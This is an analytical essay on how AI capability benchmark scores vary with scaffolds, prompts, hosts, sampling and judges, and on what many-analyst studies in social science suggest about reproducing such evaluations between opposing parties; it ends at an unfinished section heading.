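# Structuring AI capability evaluations so that hostile parties can replicate them

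## What an opponent needs in order to repeat an AI capability test

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. Most evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies quote the scores when they launch a product, and governments use them to judge, for example, whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. A hostile party is someone who has a stake in the result and expects the evaluator to be wrong or biased. They have little reason to accept a score unless they can repeat the test, which takes more than a copy of the questions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, uses "evaluation" to mean the whole process of measuring a model's performance, including the test conditions, the grading and how the evaluator reports the result.

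On 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, published the model's results on ARC-AGI-3 the same day. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal. Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### The choices behind a score

The evaluator starts by choosing a model version and a place to run it. ARC Prize writes a configuration for each model that names the version, the reasoning level (how much work the model does before it answers) and the limits on text length. For a closed model like Astra, the developer or its partners run the servers. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are hosted by many companies, with varying quality. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared several open models across hosts on GPQA-Diamond,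 a set of 198 hard science questions, and found that every model's score differed by host. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing. Epoch AI counted those errors as wrong answers, which it does not do in its regular testing, so the gaps between careful evaluators are probably smaller.

An opponent also needs the same task set. ARC Prize used a "semi-private" set of environments for Astra. Even with a public benchmark, the tasks actually run can differ. When OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, it ran only 477 of them because of infrastructure trouble.

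The evaluator then writes a prompt, the text that gives the model its task. Epoch AI compared four public code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond and found that each used a different set-up. One model's average score ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the prompt and other settings, though the benchmark has so few questions that the difference could be chance. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, which re-ran four benchmarks, puts the effect of prompt design at 5 to 9 percentage points.

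The scaffold, which ARC Prize and others call a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard scaffold that offers every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. ARC Prize also ran Astra with a scaffold built on OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long histories. Astra then scored 99.9%, and the run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. A gap of 37 points is unusual, but Epoch AI reports differences on SWE-bench Verified of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Changing the scaffold can also change how models rank against each other. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different scaffolds agree when ranking the same models on the same tasks, and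 found agreement ranging from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another. The low figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.577.

The token budget limits how much text a model may read and write during a task (a token is a word or a piece of one). OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to do GPQA-Diamond properly, and Epoch AI had to drop hosts that allow fewer.

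Sampling settings, such as temperature, control the randomness in the model's answers. Even at temperature zero, which should in theory remove that randomness, answers can still vary because of rounding and the way servers batch requests. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified with two scaffolds and two temperatures, running each combination ten times. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and results were no steadier at temperature zero. The number of runs therefore matters too, and most papers report only one.

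The evaluator then needs a scoring rule. A program can check a multiple-choice answer or test a piece of code, but for open-ended answers evaluators often use a second AI model as judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) traces 43.8% of the uncertainty in ratings from a safety benchmark to the choice of judge, and less than 0.5% to the wording of the prompt.

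The headline score depends on how the scored answers are aggregated. In an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, one coding model solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% if one success in five attempts was enough, and 15.5% if all five had to succeed. All three figures come from the same ten runs.

Finally, an opponent needs to know what the result is claimed to show. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure and describes the benchmark as saturated. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the company declared the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on that number. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the industry, called the result impressive but no proof of AGI. Running the test again can't settle that disagreement, since both sides accept the number.

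### Reproduction, reanalysis and replication

"Repeating" a test can mean several things, and researchers have used the terms for them loosely. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) proposes fixed meanings, which apply to AI tests with small changes.

- **Reproduction** uses the same data and the same analysis. The opponent runs the evaluator's code on the saved answers, or on the same model, and looks for the same number. It can settle a dispute over whether the published score really came out of the published procedure.
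- **Reanalysis** (the Center calls it robustness) uses the same data with a different method that someone could justify. The opponent might score the saved answers with another judge. It can settle whether the conclusion hangs on the evaluator's own choices.
- **Replication** uses new data, which for an AI test means new questions or new model runs. It can settle whether the result was luck, or a peculiarity of those particular questions.

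Reproduction and replication are hard to distinguish in AI because running the same model again produces new answers. Only re-scoring saved answers can be expected to give exactly the same result. Two runs of the same coding test, both conducted honestly, may differ by six points, so opponents who plan to re-run a model have to agree beforehand on how large a difference still counts as a match.

Passing one of these checks is weak evidence that a result would pass the others. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises checks on social and behavioural research published between 2009 and 2018. When the original authors had shared both data and code, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately, compared with 38% when analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Authors who share may also be more careful,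 so sharing may not explain the whole gap. In a separate exercise with new data, 49% of 164 papers replicated.

### Models change and questions leak

To repeat a test in full, an opponent needs access to the same AI model, which may be gone within months. OpenAI released a successor to Astra two months after Astra's launch (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), and a developer can change or withdraw a closed model at any time. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), in which researchers audited their own comparison of eight model variants, treats it as an open question whether anyone can run such a study at all ten weeks later. Once the model is gone, an opponent can re-score or reanalyse the original answers if the evaluator saved them, but cannot collect new ones. Open weights avoid most of this problem, but the programmer Simon Willison points out that they tend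 to come with only loose instructions for running them, and that hosts fill in the missing details differently.

Questions have the opposite problem, because they can't be made secret again once they are public. Developers train models on text from the internet, and a model trained on the questions may score well from memory. Evaluators therefore use held-out tests, whose questions they keep from developers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports top scores only on its semi-private and private sets for this reason. Defense One (2026) reports that the US standards agency NIST has begun a voluntary programme that tests models on blind data.

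Anyone can repeat a public test, but the test loses its value once its questions leak into training data. Keeping the questions private prevents this only if almost nobody can see them, which makes the score harder to check. Cryptographic commitments and secure hardware may ease this trade-off, but for most tests today an opponent has to take the private questions on trust.

### Who the opponent is and what they can get

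A **rival company** has engineers, money and, once a model is on sale, ordinary paid access to it. It normally cannot get a competitor's unreleased model, internal scaffold or held-out questions. Companies also turn hostile towards outside evaluators who test their products. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's official harness. OpenAI then built its own version of the harness and reported much better results in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. A developer is well placed to make such a challenge because it knows how it trained the model to work, which an outsider would have had to guess.

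A **rival government** can download open-weight models and test them on its own machines without permission, but it needs the developer's consent to test a closed model before release. Governments on good terms share some of their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan, but not China. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, records agreement in the network that evaluations should be repeatable "in principle". What to share remains an open question, because a full account of how a tester drew out a dangerous ability could help others do the same. Even friendly institutes have obtained different scores when testing the same model.

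A **critic**, such as an academic or a sceptical writer, can use public benchmarks and pay retail prices for released models. Marcus complained that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, got an advance look at Astra. OpenAI first gave access to a limited set of organisations and promised wider access within days, so the disadvantage was brief, but it came when the claims were getting the most attention. Money is a more lasting obstacle, because few individuals can spend $26,000 to check one number.

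All of these opponents need the evaluator's records. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks outside testers to keep the full inputs and outputs, the judge's logs, the model version and host, the exact code version, and all the prompt, sampling and scoring settings. But Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 public results and found that 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed for a re-run. The limit on output length was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. Their data come largely from leaderboards and automatic converters, so some of the missing settings may be in technical reports that they didn't collect. Where developers and outsiders had both reported the same model on the same benchmark, the developers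 reported fewer settings, and their entries contained none of the basic ones. For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score.

### What the error bar leaves out

Some published scores come with an error bar, a range that allows for chance. It usually covers sampling variance, which is how much the score would vary with a different draw of questions and answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits this variance into a part due to the questions and a part due to randomness in the model's answers. Adding questions shrinks both parts, and asking each question several times shrinks the second.

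There is another source of variation. Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Nonstandard Errors*, gave 164 research teams the same financial data and the same hypotheses, and the teams' estimates differed because their methods did. The standard error measures uncertainty from the sample; Menkveld and colleagues named the spread across researchers the "nonstandard error". Another name for it is between-analyst spread. If the two sources are independent, then roughly:

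total variance = sampling variance + between-analyst variance

Suppose a model answers 70% of 400 questions correctly and always answers a given prompt in the same way. The standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 400, or 2.3 points, so the usual 95% error bar is plus or minus 4.5 points. Five competent teams then test the model on the same questions, each with its own prompt and scaffold. Two get 66%, one gets 70% and two get 74%. These results have a standard deviation of 4 points, which comes entirely from the differences in prompts and scaffolds. Adding the variances (2.3² + 4²) and taking the square root gives 4.6, so an error bar that covers both sources of variation is about plus or minus 9 points for a single team's result. With 1,600 questions, the usual error bar would halve to 2.2 points, but the combined one would only fall to about 8.

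Real tests scored by a judge behave similarly. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives the general result that disagreement between AI judges adds error that asking more questions does not reduce. In two applications, one on safety ratings and one on political ideology, Messing found that the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small, so the full uncertainty was two to three times what a reader would have seen. The size of the problem varies between tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, Messing attributed only 2.7% of the variance to prompts. Messing's wider intervals are too cautious when everyone cares only about one fixed panel of judges, so two opponents who agree on the judges beforehand have less uncertainty to argue over.

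### Mistakes and judgements

When two parties get different scores, one of them may have made a mistake that it would have to admit if the other pointed it out. For example, Epoch AI found that requests for gpt-oss sent through the service OpenRouter reached one host, Amazon Bedrock, without the correct reasoning setting, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. The remedy is to open the logs, fix the mistake and rerun the test.

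A judgement is a choice that both sides could defend. Menkveld and colleagues describe the variation in their experiment as "erratic as opposed to erroneous", because no single path through the analysis was right. ARC Prize likewise says its two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions". One compares models on equal terms, and the other measures a model with the support its developer designed for it. More debugging will not close the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%. The parties can agree on a set-up before the test or publish labelled results for both, as ARC Prize did with Astra.

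Opponents have an interest in blurring the distinction between a mistake and a judgement, since only a mistake discredits the other side. In the dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI blamed the low score on a harness that discarded the model's reasoning and cut off its history. ARC Prize answered that it left out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the main disagreement was over whether ARC Prize had reached OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features available in the interface to Claude, Anthropic's rival model. If so, ARC Prize made a mistake, because it broke its own rule of equal treatment. If every model had the same minimal support, OpenAI was objecting to a judgement.

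Outsiders can sort a dispute this way only if the evaluator has written the choices down. The self-audit in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* found that the full ranking of its eight model variants did not hold up and that four further results depended on undocumented choices. One was whether to measure a tolerance in absolute or relative terms, which is a reasonable judgement call. Another was a criterion that the data were guaranteed to meet at its endpoint, which looks more like a mistake.

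## How far results move when many teams analyse the same data

For most published AI scores, only one party has reported a result, so nobody knows how much a second team's result would have differed. Researchers in other fields have measured this variation with many-analyst studies, like the finance experiment by Menkveld and colleagues, in which many teams independently answer the same question using the same dataset. The teams' answers differ because of their choices and sometimes their mistakes.

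The teams in these studies usually had little to gain from one answer over another. Their results show how much analysts' findings can differ without any hostility, so an opponent can't prove bias just by getting a different result.

### Red cards in football

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, recruited 29 teams to test whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the referees they had met during their careers. Two people who did not know the research question had rated the players' skin tone from photographs.

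The organisers compared the answers as odds ratios, here the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players divided by the odds for the lightest-skinned. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If the lightest-skinned players get a red card in 0.4% of their games, a ratio of 1.31 means the darkest-skinned players get one in about 0.52%.

The teams' estimated ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, meaning roughly that their 95% interval excluded a ratio of 1. Nine did not, and no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Anyone who wanted to deny the effect could therefore have chosen from nine analyses by teams with no stake in the result.

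The full range of estimates overstates how much the teams disagreed. Twenty-six of the 29 estimates lie between 0.89 and 1.48. The two highest, 2.88 and 2.93, were both very uncertain, and the interval for 2.93 ran from 0.11 to 78.66.

Some of the narrow intervals are more worrying. One team's ran from 1.01 to 1.05, another's from 1.20 to 1.21 and another's from 1.70 to 1.72. These intervals don't overlap, so taken at face value each result contradicts the other two, even though all three teams used the same data. Two of the three teams did not account for the same players and referees appearing repeatedly in the data, which tends to make intervals too narrow. The organisers had also converted two of the three estimates from other units. Even so, a reader who saw only one of these results would have had no hint of the other two.

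Much of the work was deciding which other facts about a player to adjust for, such as position, height or league. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations. They also chose different statistical models, from simple linear regression to Bayesian clustering. The published results still varied after the teams had commented on one another's methods and had a chance to revise their own.

Silberzahn and colleagues point out that ordinary scientific disputes give a distorted view of how much results vary between analysts. Few critics publish a reanalysis that agrees with the original, and few journals would want one, so published reanalyses nearly always disagree, whatever the quality of the first analysis. A company that re-runs a rival's AI test is presumably also more likely to announce the result if it disagrees with the rival's.

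### Brain scans

Seventy teams analysed the same set of brain scans for the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study, whose organisers reported the results in 2020. The scans came from 108 people making decisions about risk, according to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, which reuses the teams' results. Teams could start from the raw scans or from a version the organisers had cleaned up. They then answered nine yes-or-no questions, each about whether activity in a particular brain region was significantly related to some feature of the task.

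On one question, 59 of the 70 teams answered yes. On each of three others, only four did. Teams were more divided on the remaining five, with between 15 and 26 answering yes. On average, one team in five disagreed with the majority, compared with nearly one in two if the teams had answered by flipping coins.

No two teams followed the same steps. Each team mapped how strongly each point in the brain responded before giving its yes-or-no answers, and some teams with very similar maps still gave different answers. When the organisers pooled information across teams, they found clear agreement about which regions were active. Part of the disagreement therefore arose when the teams turned their maps into answers. *The Failure of Blobology*, a critique of how researchers interpret such scans, also lists the yes-or-no format as one cause of the divergence.

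Researchers have since run a similar exercise with fNIRS, a different scanning method that measures blood oxygen with light. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* compares 38 submissions. On five of seven questions about the whole group of participants, at least 80% of teams gave the same answer.

### Immigration and social policy

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams received data from a long-running international survey covering 31 countries, and immigration figures for each country. Every researcher who finished the task became a co-author whatever they found, which removed the usual incentive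 to find something striking. The teams had to submit their plans before running their models.

Seventy-one teams produced numerical results from a total of 1,253 models. Slightly more than half of the estimates showed no significant effect. About a quarter showed immigration lowering support, and 16.9% showed it raising support. Each team also gave an overall verdict, and 16 teams gave two, one for each measure of immigration. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of the 89 verdicts, supported it in 23, and judged in 12 that the data could not test it.

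To find out why the estimates varied, Breznau and colleagues listed 166 features of the models and the teams and kept the 107 that at least three teams shared. They then checked how well these features predicted the estimates. Research design choices accounted for 2.6% of the variance, and characteristics of the researchers, such as expertise and attitudes to immigration, for at most 1.2%. 95.2% of the variance remained unexplained.

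That does not mean the results were random. The organisers also simulated 2,304 models, and 23 decisions explained only about 16% of the variance in their results. These models used the same data, so their results could differ only because of how they were specified. Most of the effect therefore probably came from how the choices combined, which is hard to capture by looking at each choice separately. Opponents who try to explain a gap between two AI scores by comparing settings one at a time may face the same problem and have to re-run the other side's whole set-up.

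The teams also interpreted similar numbers differently. The share of a team's estimates that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in verdicts. Some teams also made mistakes, and changed their results after the organisers failed to reproduce them and found coding errors or models other than those the teams had meant to run.

### How much comes from vague questions

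Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the immigration study tested several hypotheses, not one. The teams could choose between two measures of immigration (four, counting alternative sources) and six measures of support for policies on subjects ranging from jobs to housing. Immigration might lower support for one policy without affecting support for another, so two teams could reach different conclusions and both be right. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had copied a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that may be suitable for testing it.

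Both points are fair. The study shows how much analysts disagree in practice when a question is loosely worded, but it can't show how much they would still disagree if the question were precise.

Two sociologists at LMU Munich tried to answer that for the football study. They read the teams' reports and found at least four versions of the question:

- Some teams measured the plain difference in red cards between dark-skinned and light-skinned players.
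- Most looked for discrimination, so they tried to adjust for other things that might lead to a red card, such as playing in defence.
- Others tried to predict red cards as well as possible, and checked whether skin tone helped.
- A few tried unorthodox methods to see what would turn up.

The sociologists settled on the question about discrimination and ran a multiverse analysis, which means they ran all 486 combinations of the choices they considered reasonable. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the teams' 1.31, but the standard deviation was only 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the 29 teams. The sociologists concluded that most of the teams' disagreement had come from the vague question.

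The comparison overstates their case. The two very uncertain estimates near 3 account for most of the teams' standard deviation of 0.45, which falls to about 0.18 without them. The 486 analyses also came from a single pair of researchers with one view of what was reasonable. As they acknowledge, their method leaves out coding errors and differences in how people prepare data. The ten teams that had clearly pursued the discrimination question are a better guide, and their results had a standard deviation of 0.10. The drop from 0.18 to 0.10 suggests that a precise question removes nearly half of the ordinary spread, though ten teams is a small sample.

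A precise question doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. The data did not include exactly how many minutes each player spent on the pitch. The sociologists calculated that a missing factor of this kind would make the effect statistically insignificant if it were even modestly linked to both skin tone and red cards. All 486 analyses shared that weakness, so their agreement doesn't rule out an error from a missing factor.

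### A random sample of 100 studies

The organisers of the earlier projects chose their own questions and may have chosen ones on which analysts were likely to disagree. To address this, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, drew a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. They picked one main claim from each study and gave it to at least five analysts, along with the original data. The analysts used whatever method they thought best and reported a single main result. In total, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

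Aczel and colleagues converted results from very different studies to a common scale, Cohen's d, so that they could compare them. For two groups, Cohen's d is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Suppose one class averages 103 points on a test and another averages 100, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 15. Cohen's d is then 3 / 15, or 0.2. Many studies do not compare two groups, and converting their results involves assumptions that don't always hold, so some of the variation may come from the conversion.

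Before the study began, the organisers decided to count two results as the same if they were within 0.05 of each other. By that standard, 34% of the reanalyses matched the original. With a tolerance of 0.20, 57% did. The median effect in the original studies was 0.43, so the first tolerance is about a ninth of that and the second is almost half.

The analysts agreed more about conclusions than about numbers. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. Every analyst agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half did for 80.

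The figure of 34 claims depends heavily on how many people reanalysed each one, because a single dissenter breaks unanimity. With twenty reanalysts per claim, it would probably be lower. The 74% does not depend on the number of reanalysts in this way, so it is the better figure to compare with other settings. If every reanalysis had had the same 74% chance of agreeing, all five reanalysts would have agreed on only about 22 claims. The actual number was higher, so the disagreement was concentrated in some of the claims.

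The reanalysts also tended to find smaller effects. The average fell from 0.73 in the original studies to 0.49, and the median from 0.43 to 0.35 (both leave out extreme values). Aczel and colleagues could not tell whether the original authors leaned towards larger effects, the reanalysts towards smaller ones, or both. Averaging the results of many analysts who all leaned the same way would even out random scatter but would not remove the shift.

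The organisers left out studies whose data they could not get or whose published results they could not reproduce, so the remaining studies may be sturdier than average. The reanalysts could also see the original paper, which may have drawn them towards its methods. Both effects would make the spread of results look smaller than it is. On the other hand, some analysts may have wanted to find something new, and some reanalyses may have been weak, which would make the spread look larger.

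### Experiments and observational data

In the random sample, experiments held up better under reanalysis than observational studies. Researchers control the conditions under which they collect data in an experiment, but not in an observational study. The football and immigration projects were both observational.

| | Experiments | Observational studies |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the sample | 36 | 64 |
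| Claims on which every reanalyst agreed with the original | 47% | 27% |
| Reanalyses that reached the original conclusion | 82% | 69% |
| Effect sizes within 0.05 of the original | 44% | 28% |

Aczel and colleagues suggest that experiments leave analysts fewer choices than observational studies do, because experiments involve fewer variables and the researchers have already controlled much of what an analyst would otherwise adjust for. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test, since they had not set out to compare the two kinds of study. Even among experiments, more than half of the claims had at least one reanalyst who disagreed.

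Larger samples did not help. Results inside and outside the tolerance came from studies of much the same size.

### Expertise

There is little sign that the outlying results came from the least qualified analysts. In the random sample, analysts who rated their own statistical expertise highly were no more likely to match the original result. *Conclusions often diverge when hundreds of researchers reanalyze the same data*, a press release from one participant's university, Goethe University Frankfurt, reports that experienced researchers with strong statistical backgrounds diverged just as often as others.

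The earlier projects had similar results. In the football study, the nine most qualified teams found a significant effect somewhat more often than the rest (78% compared with 68%), but their estimates varied about as much. Methods that other analysts rated highly gave much the same range of answers as methods they rated poorly. Breznau and colleagues found no significant link between expertise and results.

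The light-based brain-scanning study is an exception, since it lists researcher experience among the things that affected reproducibility. The other studies may also have had too narrow a range of expertise to detect a difference. Most analysts in the random sample rated their own expertise near the top of the scale, and 83% of the researchers in the immigration study had taught data analysis. The studies suggest that trained analysts disagree with one another, but they provide much less evidence about how trained analysts compare with untrained ones.

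### Small effects near a threshold

Many of these disagreements are about whether an effect is significant, and two teams can disagree about that while agreeing about the effect itself. In the football study, two teams both estimated an odds ratio of 1.28, but only one result was significant, because that team's interval (1.04 to 1.57) excluded 1 and the other's (0.77 to 2.13) did not. Likewise, all 486 of the Munich sociologists' analyses gave estimates above 1, but only 68% were significant.

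This probably accounts for some of the disagreement in the random sample too. Among the reanalysts who did not reach the original conclusion, about eleven found no effect or an inconclusive result for every one who found the opposite effect. Some of those null or inconclusive results must have come close to supporting the original conclusion.

The significance threshold can't explain all of the disagreement, though. The comparisons of effect sizes involve no significance test, and 43% of the reanalyses still differed from the original by more than 0.20. In the immigration study, teams found significant effects in both directions, and those results conflict unless the teams were answering different questions.

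### What carries over to AI tests

AI capability tests resemble experiments in that the evaluator chooses the tasks, gives every model the same ones and can collect more answers if there is money. Analysts don't have to adjust for background variables such as a football player's height or league. If the contrast between experiments and observational studies holds for AI, two opponents who analyse the same saved answers should agree more often than the football and immigration teams did, at least when the test has an answer key. This is an inference from other fields, and even there the contrast was exploratory.

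Many-analyst studies are a weaker comparison when each side runs the AI model itself, because the teams in those studies all start from the same file, while the two sides each produce their own data with their own set-up. The 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the scaffold used to produce the answers, not from how they were analysed. Many-analyst figures leave out this source of variation, so they are more likely to understate the spread between independent tests of a model than to overstate it.

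Disagreement also means something different when teams are measuring what a model can do. The median estimate from the 29 teams that analysed the football data is a reasonable best guess, because a team could err in either direction. But if one team gets a model to complete a task and 28 fail, the model can do it, and the 28 probably used worse prompts or scaffolds. A high score therefore deserves more weight than a low one, unless it came from leaked questions, a faulty scoring rule or the luckiest of many attempts. The team with the higher score can give its opponent the set-up to run, which would settle some disputes that the football analysts could only argue about.

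Skill may matter more in AI testing than it did in the many-analyst studies. Teams in those studies analysed a finished dataset, and none of the studies tested the different skill of getting the best performance out of a model.

The question "Can this model help someone carry out a cyberattack?" is as open to interpretation as the hypothesis about immigration. Testers could reasonably choose different targets, assume different levels of attacker skill and allow different numbers of attempts. Opponents who settle these points before testing will still disagree, but about fewer things.

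A pass mark, like a significance threshold, can turn a small difference in results into opposite conclusions. Suppose a government treats a model as dangerous if it solves half the tasks in a test. Two teams that measure 48% and 52% would disagree about whether the model is dangerous, even though identical runs of one coding test have differed by up to six points. If both teams publish their scores and error bars along with their verdicts, readers can see how close the results are.

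Teams can also agree closely on a wrong result. If five teams test a model on questions it has memorised, they may all report nearly the same inflated score.

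## What narrows the spread between analysts

Most many-analyst studies measure only how much the analysts' answers differ. A few have also changed the analysts' working conditions, by adding rounds of feedback or removing choices, to see whether the answers moved closer together. In 2026, researchers began running similar experiments with AI agents, which write and run their own code and can analyse a dataset for a few dollars.

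### Feedback from other researchers

Menkveld and colleagues gave their 164 finance teams 720 million trade records for a European share-index future and asked how much six features of the market had changed per year between 2002 and 2018. The features ranged from abstract ones, such as market efficiency, to plain quantities, such as clients' share of trading. The organisers measured the spread as the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the teams' estimates. This measure ignores extreme answers, such as one team's estimate that market efficiency changed by 74,491% a year.

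For market efficiency, the teams' estimates had an interquartile range of 6.7 percentage points. The median standard error was 2.5 points, so sampling error alone would produce an interquartile range of about 3.4 points (1.35 × 2.5). The choice of team therefore added about twice as much scatter as the choice of sample. For the other five questions, this ratio ranged from about 0.6 to 1.6. It was lowest for the two questions about simple shares, where teams had fewer decisions to make.

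The teams then had three chances to revise. First, two experienced researchers commented anonymously on each team's paper. Next, every team read the five highest-rated papers, with the authors' names removed. Finally, each team gave an estimate that it no longer had to support with code, so it could adopt a number from a paper it admired. The table shows how much of the original spread disappeared at each step, calculated from the organisers' regression results and averaged over the six questions.

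| Step | Fall in the interquartile range | Fall in the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Comments from two reviewers | 13% | 41% |
| Reading the five top-rated papers | 24% | 21% |
| Final estimate without code | 10% | 6% |
| All steps together | 47% | 68% |

Only the overall changes are statistically solid, because the changes at most single steps could be due to chance. If the single-step results are taken at face value, reviewers' comments mainly pulled in the extreme estimates, while most of the narrowing in the middle came after the teams read the top-rated papers. Some teams may have recognised a better method in those papers and others may have copied a respected answer, but the experiment can't separate the two. Every team also went through every step, so some of the improvement may have come from making another attempt.

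Reproducible code predicted agreement between teams better than strong credentials did. An outside agency scored how well each team's code reproduced its results, and a score one standard deviation higher went with a 25% smaller interquartile range of estimates. The same increase in reviewers' ratings went with a 33% smaller range. Better credentials went with a range about 3% larger, although well-qualified teams produced fewer extreme estimates.

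The teams also underestimated how much they disagreed. Menkveld and colleagues offered cash prizes for predicting the standard deviation of all the teams' estimates, and the average prediction was 72% too low. The few absurd estimates explain part of the error, but most teams still guessed too low on five of the six questions when the organisers removed the top and bottom 2.5% of estimates. An analyst whose result differs from a rival's is therefore likely to read too much into the difference.

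### Finding the choices that matter

A multiverse analysis, like the one the Munich sociologists ran on the football data, can also show which choices cause the spread. The analyst groups the results from all the combinations of choices by the option taken at one decision, often called a fork, and compares the groups. If the groups look alike, that fork contributes little to the spread.

Suppose two opponents disagree about which of three prompts, two AI judges and two ways of treating unanswered questions to use in an AI test. Trying every combination gives 12 scores. If the six scores from one judge average 61% and the six from the other average 70%, while the averages for the three prompts are within a point of each other, the opponents can stop arguing about prompts.

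One of the finance questions had nine forks, which combined into 6,912 possible paths. Menkveld and colleagues ran only the paths that teams had taken and gave more weight to the more popular ones. These simplified paths produced about as much spread as the teams had, but they predicted individual teams' estimates poorly.

Two of the most influential analytical choices were the statistical model and how often a team sampled the data. About 60% of teams had averaged percentage changes, which is misleading when a quantity fluctuates widely. If something goes from 100 to 200 and back to 100, its net change is zero, but its percentage changes (+100% and −50%) average +25%. Scaling daily averages up to a year multiplies the error. For market efficiency, the median estimate from teams' analyses that used percentage changes was −23,000% a year with daily data, −200% with monthly data and −4.56%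 with yearly data. Models based on logarithms or a straight trend line did not have this problem.

Averaging daily percentage changes gives −23,000% a year, which no one could defend as an opinion about the market, so it looks more like a mistake than a judgement. A multiverse analysis that includes such a method counts its result alongside the sensible ones unless someone excludes it.

Another fork, which was easy to miss, was the sign of the percentage change when a negative number becomes more negative. 79% of teams recorded a negative change and 21% a positive one. The organisers suspect that each team thought there was only one way to do it. This was the most influential fork on the question about clients' trading revenue.

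### Fixed instructions and prepared data

Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, took choices away from analysts in stages. They asked 146 teams to estimate how much DACA, a US programme that lets some immigrants who arrived as children stay and work, had raised the chance that eligible people worked full-time. Each team did the task three times, first with few restrictions. The second time, the organisers specified whom to count as eligible, whom to compare them with, and how to make the comparison. The third time, they kept that design and also supplied a dataset they had cleaned.

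When analysts chose their own methods, the interquartile range of their estimates was 3.1 percentage points. Fixing the design should have narrowed the range, but it widened it to 4.0 points. Giving analysts cleaned data reduced it to 2.4 points.

Huntington-Klein and Portner mainly blame the failure of the fixed design on teams that did not follow it properly. Following the instructions exactly would have produced a sample of about 17,000 people. The median team had about 25,000, and at least one had more than 12 million. The design may also have failed because it led most teams to use far smaller samples than before, and in a small sample the same difference in method can move the answer further. The median standard error doubled from 0.7 to 1.4 points.

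The improvement from cleaned data is also less certain than it looks. The middle of the distribution narrowed, but the fall in overall variance was not statistically significant, and individual estimates still ran from −81 to +65 points. The median estimate roughly doubled, from 2.6 points when teams had free choice to 5.1 with cleaned data, presumably in part because the definition of who was eligible was narrower. If the organisers had made an error in cleaning the data, all the teams would have inherited it and agreed just as closely.

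Peer review made no detectable difference. The organisers randomly assigned two-thirds of the researchers to review a partner's work after each task. Revising was optional and most chose not to, so this was a weak version of journal peer review.

These results are a reason to share files rather than descriptions for AI tests. Opponents who work from a written scoring rule can implement it differently, as the economists did with a written research design. Sharing a scoring script and a set of saved answers makes such differences much less likely.

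### Analysts who want a particular answer

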